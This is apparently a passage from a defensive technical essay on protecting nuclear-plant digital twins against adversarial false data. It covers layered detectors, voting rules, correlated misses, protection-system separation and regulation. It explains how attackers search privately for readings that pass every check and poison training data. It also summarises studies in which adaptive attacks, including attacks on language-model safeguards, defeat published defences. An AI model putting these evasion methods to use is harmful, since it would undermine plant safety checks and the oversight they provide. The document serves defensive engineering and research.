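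Output validation monitors the twin's output over hours or weeks. It should catch slow drifts, as well as states that satisfy the heat balance but don't match how this particular plant behaves, such as a 10% rise in flow at an unchanged pump speed. Kampourakis and colleagues designed a detector for this stage that learns from normal records alone, so engineers can train it without examples of attacks.

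A rule then determines whether the output is accepted, held or rejected. An accepted output goes to the operator or controller. If the output is held, the display keeps the last accepted value, marked with its age, while someone compares the readings with a protected sensor. If it is rejected, operators stop using the twin and return to their ordinary instruments. During a transient, an output can be held only briefly, because if the coolant warms by 0.1 K per second, a held temperature is off by 6 K after a minute. An attacker could trigger alarms to put the twin out of use, so the plant has to be able to run without it.

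When the defences are combined, every test should work on the raw readings and run every time. The Burgers' equation defence that Roy and colleagues tested includes a filter that smooths the input before it reaches the model. If the physics check received the smoothed values too, the filter might already have removed the contradiction that the check is meant to detect. In Argonne's proposed scheme, only readings that a statistical screen flags go on to the physics check, so both stages must detect an attack. If each stage independently catches 70% of attacks, that arrangement catches 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, fewer than either stage alone.

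Defences can also work against each other. In the earlier coolant example, the ordinarily trained twin predicts 2 °C of warming for each 1% of extra power, and the adversarially trained twin predicts 1.2 °C. Suppose output validation raises an alarm when the prediction and the thermometer differ by 0.8 °C. An attacker can add 0.4% to the ordinary twin's power reading before the alarm sounds, or 0.67% to the adversarially trained twin's. The prediction is wrong by 0.8 °C either way, so the validator's threshold sets the largest hidden error, and adversarial training does not reduce it. The adversarially trained twin also understates the warming from a genuine 5% rise in power by 4 °C, which triggers a false alarm.

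### Any alarm or a majority?

The simplest rule for combining tests is to act if a reading fails any one of them. Majority voting requires a reading to fail at least two of three tests. The table assumes that the tests run once a minute and err independently, and that each misses 30% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of normal readings.

| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
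| One test alone | 30% | 5,256 |
| Any of three | 2.7% | 15,611 |
| At least two of three | 21.6% | 157 |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.5 |

If each test independently misses 30% of attacks, all three miss 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) and exactly two miss another 18.9% (3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7). A majority vote misses the attack in both cases. Majority voting removes 97% of one test's false alarms but only reduces missed attacks from 30% to 21.6%.

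Voting suits three thermometers in the same pipe, because all three should respond to the same fault, but the tests in this chain detect different faults. If the false flow contradicts the heat balance but passes the other two tests, a majority vote overrides the only correct alarm. An attacker also needs to pass only two of the three tests.

A graded rule seems better. It would hold the output after one alarm and reject it after two, or after a single alarm from a check that uses a protected sensor. At the error rates in the table, this rule would still hold about 43 outputs a day, so each test needs a false-alarm rate far below 1% before anyone combines them.

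### When the tests miss the same attacks

Tests rarely err independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two tests with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two tests each miss 30% of attacks, the share that both miss is 9% + 21% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That share is 9% if ρ is 0, 19.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 30% if ρ is 1, in which case the second test catches nothing that the first missed.

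A small group of attacks that passes everything does most of the damage. Suppose 10% of attacks pass all three tests for a shared reason, and each test independently misses 22.2% of the rest. Each test still misses 30% overall, so its own results look the same as before. But together the three now miss

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222³ ≈ 11%

That is four times the independent figure, although the correlation between any two tests is only 0.26.

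Even the 11% figure applies only to attacks drawn at random from a test set, whereas a real attacker chooses which attack to use. If the attacker finds one set of false readings that passes all three tests, it will pass every time the plant is in the same condition. An attacker with a stolen copy of the twin and its tests can search for such a set in private. If 2.7% of candidates pass and each try is an independent draw, the chance of finding one is about 50% after 25 tries and 94% after 100. Multiplying the rates is still useful for estimating how many accidental faults would slip through, because faults such as sensor wear aren't chosen to evade the tests.

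### What the tests have in common

Shared sensors are the most direct reason the defences can miss the same attack. If the input screen, the heat balance and the validator all take flow from one meter, a false reading from that meter affects all three. False readings that match a possible plant state, like those Liu and colleagues derived for power grids, can pass any number of tests that use only the same data.

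Shared training data has a similar effect. If a twin and a validator learned from the same year of records, both are unreliable during a rare type of startup that didn't occur that year. If an attacker poisoned those records, both have learned the same false relationship. False alarms also coincide. A pump replacement may trigger all three tests at once, and majority voting then loses most of the advantage shown in the table.

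In many plants, one data historian supplies the live readings, the training records and the baseline for "normal", so one intrusion can affect every stage. BALLAST, the water-treatment design, partly avoids this. Its mass-balance monitor needs no training, so poisoned training records don't affect it, and it reads the valve and pump commands from the controllers' messages. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues use a security chip to confirm that nobody has altered the twin's model file, but this doesn't show whether the training records were sound.

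A less obvious weakness is that a surrogate model and the check on its output may rely on the same simulator. If that simulator overestimates the heat transfer in a steam generator by 10%, the surrogate learns the same error, and the check misses it because it only tests how closely the surrogate matches the simulator. Roy and colleagues used one solver both to supply the training answers and to judge the results in their Burgers' equation tests. That is reasonable for a textbook equation, which a solver can compute very accurately, but a plant simulator is an approximation. Comparing the twin with plant measurements that were not used to calibrate the simulator would reveal the error.

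### Running several different models

Roy and colleagues suggest combining several neural operators of different designs. In their heat-exchanger study, attacks made for one model caused errors of at least 30% in another in only 2% to 36% of cases, so they argue that one false input is unlikely to mislead several models at once. They did not test such a combination against attacks.

The transfer rates are less reassuring than they look. They come from attacks that altered a single input, and even a search aimed directly at each model, when limited to one input, reached the 30% error mark in only 9% to 25% of cases. A transfer rate of 36% isn't low by comparison, although the transferred attacks had all worked on their first model and so may come from easier cases. The rates also exclude smaller errors, which were much easier to cause.

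More importantly, an attack made for one model was never chosen to mislead the others. Imagine two models and three readings, a, b and c, of which the attacker may change one by up to one unit. The resulting errors are

model 1: 10a + 6c
model 2: 10b + 6c

Suppose an attack succeeds if it causes an error greater than 5. The best attack on the first model changes a, which causes an error of 10 in that model and none in the second. The best attack on the second model changes b, which causes no error in the first. The transfer rate is therefore zero in both directions. But an attacker can still succeed against both models by changing c, which causes an error of 6 in each. Comparing the two outputs wouldn't reveal this attack, because both are wrong by the same amount.

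Accurate models of the heat exchanger share a weakness because they all respond to a false inlet velocity in the same way. Adding more of these models makes their agreement more convincing but doesn't make the result they agree on any more correct.

Comparing several models can still expose errors specific to one design. POD-DeepONet barely uses the heat readings that cause errors in S-DeepONet, so a large disagreement between the two would be a good warning. But these are mostly the same kind of errors that adversarial training reduces, so the two defences overlap.

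### The record in machine learning

Researchers have tested combined defences most thoroughly on image classifiers. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, and all three failed against an attacker who knew the defence. One combination rejected an image if any of three detectors flagged it. Getting past all three detectors took changes only about 60% larger than those needed to mislead the unprotected classifier, and the changes were still invisible to the eye.

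That study also shows that low transfer rates between detectors do not mean that combining them will stop an attack designed to pass them all. Attacks designed to pass one of the detectors passed the other two only 18% and 21% of the time, which is within the range Roy and colleagues measured, but an attack aimed at all three succeeded.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of their developers had already tried adaptive attacks. The group got around every one, and no single attack would have worked on them all. Three of the 13 combined several models:

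| Combination | Reported accuracy under attack | After a tailored attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models trained to differ from one another | 48% | 0% |
| Models whose answers form an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Majority vote of three models with different numerical precision | 13.5% (larger changes allowed) | 1.5% |

Adding a defence to adversarial training often gave less protection than adversarial training alone. One defence rebuilt each image from a random selection of its pixels. When it was combined with adversarial training, the model's accuracy under attack was 32%, compared with more than 40% for adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues say the extra defence probably also obstructed the attack used during training, so the model was never trained on the worst cases.

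Recent results for language models are similar. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences meant to stop users or hidden instructions from making a model misbehave. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The paper tested each defence separately, so its results don't measure what a combination would add.

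Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a combination of seven safeguards around a small language model. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and replies as harmful or harmless, cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six made no clear difference. A different kind of attack then succeeded 19% of the time against the strong safeguard, with one thirtieth of the search effort. One of the weaker safeguards distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the requests that the attacker had adapted to it.

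They also compared the whole stack's performance with predictions based on each defence's separate results. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than predicted. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test requests, against a predicted 60%. Engineers who test each defence alone and then calculate the combined performance could therefore underestimate both misses and false alarms.

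An image classifier and all its detectors analyse the same pixels, which the attacker controls. A plant can have a second flow meter on a separate cable, and an attacker who can't reach that meter's reading can't change it, however long they search for an attack. The results from image classifiers are therefore strong evidence against stacking more analyses of the same data, but much weaker evidence against adding a protected measurement.

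### The nearest tests on physical systems

Power grids provide the closest comparison. *ConAML* (2020) describes false meter readings that pass both the grid's residual test and a machine-learning detector. The attacker searches among changes that satisfy the grid's equations for one that also passes the detector. A physics check narrows the attacker's options, but the attack can still succeed if any remaining option passes the detector.

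Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, tried to stop such attacks in simulated grids. They replaced the single detector with a pool of neural networks that vote, trained some of them adversarially and planned to renew the pool regularly. The pool detected up to 94.2% of the attacks. Detection rose above 99% when the operator also changed the electrical properties of some power lines, which made the attacker's equations out of date.

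This design includes a version of all three defences, but the attacker knows only the old detector and the old grid settings. An intruder who can read the new settings or steal the new pool would be harder to stop. Chen and colleagues rely on earlier work for the estimate that changing the lines every few hours leaves an attacker too little time to learn them. Operators also have fewer harmless ways to change the physics of a reactor than of a grid. Varying a pump's speed slightly might serve the same purpose, but it would disturb the plant, as a watermark does.

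No published study seems to have tested all three defences together on a nuclear digital twin. In their heat-exchanger paper, Roy and colleagues suggest investigating combined models, physics-based detection, training for lower sensitivity and formal verification, and they expect none of these to be enough alone.

Their Burgers' equation study combined two defences, and its results allow a rough test of whether the gains multiply. Targeted training alone cut the error under attack from 12.15% to 1.74%, and the input filter alone cut it to 2.64%. If each had kept its full effect when combined with the other, the error would have fallen to

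12.15 × (1.74 / 12.15) × (2.64 / 12.15) ≈ 0.38%

The measured figure was 0.83%, more than twice as high. The combination was still better than either defence alone, but the two seem to have removed some of the same errors. Some of the remaining error may also be ordinary inaccuracy that neither could remove.

### What a fair test would contain

A fair test must begin with a written description of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers from two kinds of black-box attacker, one who sees the scores behind each output and one who sees only the output. A plant test must also state which readings and commands the attacker can change, whether the attacker can alter stored records, and which sensors are out of reach. Those sensors need particular scrutiny, since a chain of defences that depends on one of them can look strong merely because the test excluded tampering with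 it.

Attackers should start after the defenders have fixed every threshold, and they should target the whole chain, including the rule for holding and rejecting outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes this order part of its definition of an adaptive attack. If the defenders change anything afterwards, the attackers should try again. The paper also recommends scoring each case by the attack that does best on it. If two attacks each succeed in a different half of the cases, reporting the better average gives 50%, although an attacker who can choose between them succeeds every time.

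The attackers also need enough time and more than one method. Against the models trained to differ from one another, Tramèr and colleagues tuned a standard attack better and ran it longer, which cut accuracy from 48% to 10%. Repeated runs and a second method cut it to zero. Stopping early would have made the defence look partly successful. Testers should also run the chain with each stage removed in turn, which would show whether one stage provides nearly all the protection, as in the language-model stack.

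The combined defences have to be tested on a simulated or physical plant that responds to its controller. Altered recordings, such as those from Argonne's sodium loop, can't show what happens after a false reading makes a controller open a valve, because the recorded data are fixed. A full plant simulator can show the controller's reaction, the resulting readings, and the effect of holding or rejecting an output. Tests on a physical loop would then show whether the result still holds with real noise and delays.

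The test should cover normal operation as thoroughly as attacks, including startups, power changes, maintenance and failed sensors. It should report the number of false alarms and how many hours the twin was unavailable. If false alarms occur at random, a chain must run for about three years without one to show with 95% confidence that it averages no more than one a year. The defence itself may also disturb the plant. BALLAST caused no safety violation in 50 normal runs, but as Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues point out, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8% of runs.

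Finally, the test should measure harm as lost safety margin, the distance between the plant's real condition and a safety limit. Suppose coolant normally runs 30 °C below its limit. One attack stays hidden for a day and warms the coolant by 1 °C, leaving 29 °C of margin. Another triggers an alarm within two minutes, but the coolant has warmed by 25 °C by the time operators have responded, leaving only 5 °C. Under a detection rate, the first attack counts as a failure for the defences and the second as a success, even though the second did more harm.

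## What protects the reactor if the twin is fooled?

Fooling the twin doesn't necessarily make the reactor unsafe, because the plant doesn't rely on the twin to shut down. A separate protection system measures a few critical quantities, such as neutron flux, coolant pressure and temperature, and inserts the control rods when readings cross fixed limits. Because this system is separate and doesn't make forecasts or learn from data, deceiving the twin has no direct effect on it.

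### Separate channels and fixed limits

Large reactors commonly have four channels for each protected quantity, each with its own sensor, power supply and electronics. The reactor trips, or shuts down automatically, when any two channels cross the limit. One broken sensor can therefore neither cause a trip nor prevent one. If each channel independently fails to respond 1% of the time, the system fails only when at least three do:

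4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about four times in a million.

Suppose the limit on reactor power is 110% and a twin advises an automatic controller that aims for 100%. If a false reading makes the twin understate power by 15%, the controller will withdraw rods until the twin shows 100%, when true power would be 118%. The protection system uses its own detectors, so it would trip the reactor at 110%. But if the twin understates power by only 8%, true power settles at about 109% and the reactor doesn't trip. It could then run for weeks with much less margin than its operators believe.

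American rules require much of this separation. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff reviewing digital safety equipment, lists the main design criteria. Criterion 24 limits connections between protection and control systems. Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental rod withdrawal. Criterion 26 requires two independent ways of controlling the chain reaction, each working on a different principle.

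A fooled twin that withdraws a rod causes much the same event as a control system malfunction that does so, and the protection system should already be able to handle it. However, Criterion 25 covers single malfunctions, and an attacker could use a twin to send several wrong commands at once. Engineers who connect a twin to a plant's controls therefore need to analyse combinations of commands, or build in limits that prevent the dangerous ones.

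The NRC also expects safety equipment to have no electronic path for an intruder, and accepts one-way hardware for this purpose. Isolation of this kind worked at India's Kudankulam plant in 2019, where, according to NDTV, malware got into the administrative network but did not affect the control systems. A twin may sit on the less protected side of such a barrier, as PUR-1's does, so a similar intrusion could reach the twin without reaching the reactor.

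Calibration can undermine the protection system's separation from the twin. Technicians adjust neutron detectors to match a heat balance, so any error in the balance carries over to the detectors. If a fooled twin supplied a heat balance 10% too low, the detectors would read 90% at full power, and a trip set at 110% would occur at a true power of 122%. Trips on temperature or pressure might act sooner, but plants should still keep the twin out of any calibration of protection sensors.

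### When every channel fails together

The four-in-a-million figure assumes that channels fail independently. But four identical channels running the same software can all fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If just 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four, the system fails at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of the time, or five times in 10,000. This rate is more than 100 times higher, and adding a fifth identical channel would hardly reduce it.

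Testing can't rule out such failures, because most digital systems are too complex to test fully. The NRC has traditionally addressed this by combining defence in depth with diversity. Defence in depth means successive layers of protection, all of which must fail before the public comes to harm. Diversity means the layers use different measurements, equipment or principles, so one flaw is unlikely to defeat them all.

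*Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the Commission's revised 2023 policy. An applicant must analyse each common-cause failure that could plausibly matter. If the risk is significant and other measures don't deal with it, the plant needs a diverse backup. The backup can be ordinary equipment of good enough quality, and it can work automatically, or by hand if there is time. The applicant must show that the same cause is unlikely to disable the backup too. This would be difficult if the backup were a twin that takes its data from the protection system's sensors.

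Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes a similar position in its Safety Assessment Principles, which set goals instead of prescribing designs and call for redundancy, diversity and physical segregation. ONR does not generally accept a claim that common-cause failure will defeat a redundant system less often than once in 100,000 demands, so it would not generally accept a figure of four in a million.

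Neither approach was designed mainly to stop attackers. The NRC's guidance defines a common-cause failure as the result of a hidden design defect, and treats such failures as too unlikely to include in the normal design basis. An attacker can deliberately make several channels fail together, so past failure rates don't apply. Diverse equipment still helps, because the attacker has to find more than one way in.

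### What a false output can do in each role

The possible harm grows as people hand more decisions to the twin. The table ranks four roles and includes Hahn and colleagues' ratings where they have a comparable category. On their scale of 0 to 4, a 2 means an upset that designers expect during a plant's life.

| Role of the twin | What a false output could cause | What would stop or limit it | Rating |
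| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance planning | Needless repairs, or a worn pump left in service until it fails | Inspections, ordinary alarms, spare equipment | 0 |
| Advice to operators | Misdiagnosis, an unneeded shutdown, a wrong action on a pump or valve | Independent displays, procedures, the protection system | Not rated |
| Control within limits | Lost output, extra wear, eroded margin | Fixed limits on commands, local controllers, the protection system | 2 to 3 |
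| Autonomous control | All of these at once, without a person to notice | The protection system, cooling that needs no power or commands | 3 |

Control from remote cloud computers has a rating of 2 to 3. Hahn and colleagues suggest restricting it to functions that can't reduce safety, and with that restriction, a rating of 2 seems more suitable.

The zero for maintenance depends on which equipment the twin covers. A standby safety pump is idle on most days, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. If such a pump has a 0.1% chance of failing each month and is tested monthly, it will have an undetected fault about 0.05% of the time. If the plant switched to yearly tests because of a fooled twin's output, the figure would be about 0.6%, twelve times as high. Fixed test schedules in the plant's licence prevent this, provided nobody relaxes them based on the twin's output.

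Hahn and colleagues give their highest rating, 4, only to models that engineers use to design a plant. Errors in such a model can end up in the safety equipment, including the limits at which the protection system acts. Designers normally compare several models with experiments, so one corrupted model shouldn't determine a safety limit.

If an attacker fools a twin in service, the most likely serious result is a shutdown, as Spirito and Lamb concluded from their attacks on a simulated plant. A shutdown is safe but expensive. A 1,000-megawatt plant selling electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in revenue each day it is shut down. An attacker who wanted only to cause this loss could do so by triggering the protection system, without having to defeat it.

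### The operator as a check

In the first two roles, a person stands between the twin and the plant, but that person can check the twin independently only with information from another source. An operator who sees only the twin's display can do little more than agree with it. The 2023 policy helps because it requires control-room displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the digital safety system. However, Veil notes that applicants may propose another approach if the plant is as safe without them.

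People also tend to trust automation too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared volunteers who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable, but volunteers who had it missed events it failed to flag, and some followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. The volunteers were not trained reactor operators, who follow written procedures and work in teams, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a control room.

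A mistaken diagnosis can defeat safety equipment that works. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received its signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread a high water level as a sign of too much coolant and cut the cooling back. About half the core melted. No attacker was involved and the plant had no twin, but a twin that wrongly showed the reactor full of coolant could encourage the same mistake.

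The oilfield simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues showed that diagnoses can be wrong. Language models that explain a diagnosis to operators, like the one in the Argonne experiment, are useful when the diagnosis is right, but a fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis may be more persuasive than an alarm alone.

Operators should therefore see the readings behind a twin's advice and confirm them on an instrument that the twin doesn't use. A twin's output should never be enough to justify the most dangerous actions, such as stopping emergency cooling or bypassing a trip.

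### Responding to a suspected attack

Once someone suspects the twin has been compromised, the plant needs a way to take it out of use and later restore it. *Protecting and Defending against Autonomous Control Systems and Digital Twin Cyber Attacks* (Spirito, Zhang and Hossain, 2023), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes a procedure for attacks on hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model is built and trained. Software counts drops in performance and suspicious changes to those settings. When the count passes a threshold, it restores trusted settings, alerts staff and may pause training.

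These measures are sensible but incomplete. Restoring the settings doesn't undo what the model already learned under the bad ones, so engineers should also restore a trusted copy of the whole model. Pausing training prevents further damage, but the faulty model keeps producing outputs unless someone takes it out of service.

The evidence is also thin. The group tested its control method using a temperature model linked to a simulator of a generic pressurised-water reactor, but its worked example of a defence concerns a fictional bank. In that example, the attack makes a sensor's readings fluctuate, and the defence applies a moving average until they match the twin again. In a reactor, this could be harmful because smoothing a genuine temperature spike would hide it and make the twin look right.

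Hahn and colleagues recommend four broader protections: verifying the model, measuring the uncertainty of its predictions, protecting the integrity of its data, and relying on physical safety features. They warn that overconfidence "can be disastrous" when someone has chosen the inputs to mislead. An uncertainty estimate helps if it widens for unfamiliar readings, but it would probably stay narrow for a false flow reading within the normal range. Uncertainty is also difficult to calculate in real time with current methods.

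For autonomous control, Hahn and colleagues rank uncertainty first and physical safety second. The opposite order would be better because a reactor that cools itself without pumps or commands stays safe even when the uncertainty estimate is wrong. It would also fit their argument elsewhere that physical safety may be the only measure that could make twins acceptable in nuclear plants.

### What regulators ask of learned models

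No regulator discussed here has set a specific test that a learned twin must pass. In 2024, the NRC examined its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded that the existing framework is generally sufficient for artificial intelligence, though some areas need clarification. One is safety software, where Nuclear Engineering International reports that the guides are adequate for AI but may need additions. (The NRC now calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order in September 2026, according to its *Super Intelligence* page.)

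Showing that a learned model meets the general requirements is difficult. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official describes the rules as flexible but says verifying that a model is explainable and interpretable is "more nuanced". The agency was then considering a single central guide. An NRC working group discussed nine options for guidance and judged that five might suit particular purposes. In September 2026 the agency was still holding workshops on its progress.

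The NRC, ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. It offers non-binding principles for using AI safely and securely. The NRC has since begun work with French and German organisations to put principles into practice, but this work concerns software that helps regulators analyse text, such as reports of plant events, so it won't determine whether a learned model may move a control rod.

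The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments but doesn't license reactors. One of its directors told NDTV in 2026 that hackers had already attacked nuclear plants and that the agency was helping countries prevent such attacks. Its head, Rafael Grossi, promised "human-in-the-loop guarantees" for the agency's own inspection tools, so his remark is not a rule for plant operators.

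Cybersecurity rules are more concrete. Existing American power plants must protect the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency preparedness. The eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, a newer rule for advanced reactors, scales protection to the potential consequences of a cyberattack. It covers digital functions that prevent a large off-site radiation dose and those needed for physical security. A twin that only plans maintenance or improves output would probably fall outside the rule, so the owner would have to decide how much protection it needs.

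In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed letting applicants for new conventional licences choose this newer rule too. Its draft guidance for the older rule would cut about 19% of the listed security controls, on the grounds that they concern general computer hygiene more than safety. The proposal would also abolish a separate system for reporting cyber events. No plant has ever used that system, but this doesn't prove there were no incidents, because plants reported through the ordinary safety and security channels instead.

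Rules also depend on enforcement. NS Energy reports that Britain's Sellafield fuel site pleaded guilty in 2024 to charges over cybersecurity gaps that lasted from 2019 to 2023, although ONR inspectors had repeatedly raised them.

### An economic threat, or a growing dependence?

Chatham House, a British policy institute, sees "only a small possibility" that a cyber operation could cause a meltdown or a significant release of radiation. According to NS Energy, it bases this on defence in depth and backup equipment. Its report gives more attention to stolen information, damaged equipment and lost electricity supply, which could affect hospitals and other services. Its view of the meltdown risk is a judgement rather than a calculated probability, but it agrees with how existing plants work, because an attacker who fools a twin still has to defeat equipment that doesn't use the twin.

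The opposing view is that new reactors will depend more on twins and have fewer people to question the twins' outputs. *How Hollywood-Style “Break in” Rooms Are Securing the Future of Nuclear* (Lusk, 2026) describes small modular reactors as more automated, with smaller crews and more remote access. SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'* quotes PUR-1's associate director, Stylianos Chatzidakis, who imagines staff monitoring several reactors from "hundreds or thousands of miles away". Chatham House itself expects small reactors to lose the protection of complete isolation because their operators need remote access.

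Smaller crews don't necessarily raise the risk of a radiation release. The NRC's new rules for advanced reactors let operators at certain plants work under a general licence instead of individual ones, but the design has to keep the public safe without relying on them to control an accident. Small reactors also produce less heat after shutdown, and designers can build in security from the start. For severe accidents, the Chatham House view may therefore hold even better for a well-designed small reactor than for an old large one.

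Economic harm could grow, though, because small reactors are designed to be alike. If ten 50-megawatt units share one twin and receive the same corrupted update, all ten might shut down together, and the grid would lose 500 megawatts. This would be a common-cause failure across the fleet, and separate protection systems would not prevent the outage. Operators could reduce the risk by updating one unit first and keeping the old model running on the others for comparison.

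Remote operation also makes the operator a less reliable backup. In a conventional control room, an operator can check an independent display and trip the reactor by hand. A remote operator receives both the twin's output and the other readings over a network, and sends manual commands back over it. An attacker who controls that network may be able to make the other readings match the twin's false output and block the operator's commands. A remotely operated reactor therefore needs an automatic trip on site that works without the network, and the twin must not be able to change the trip's limits.
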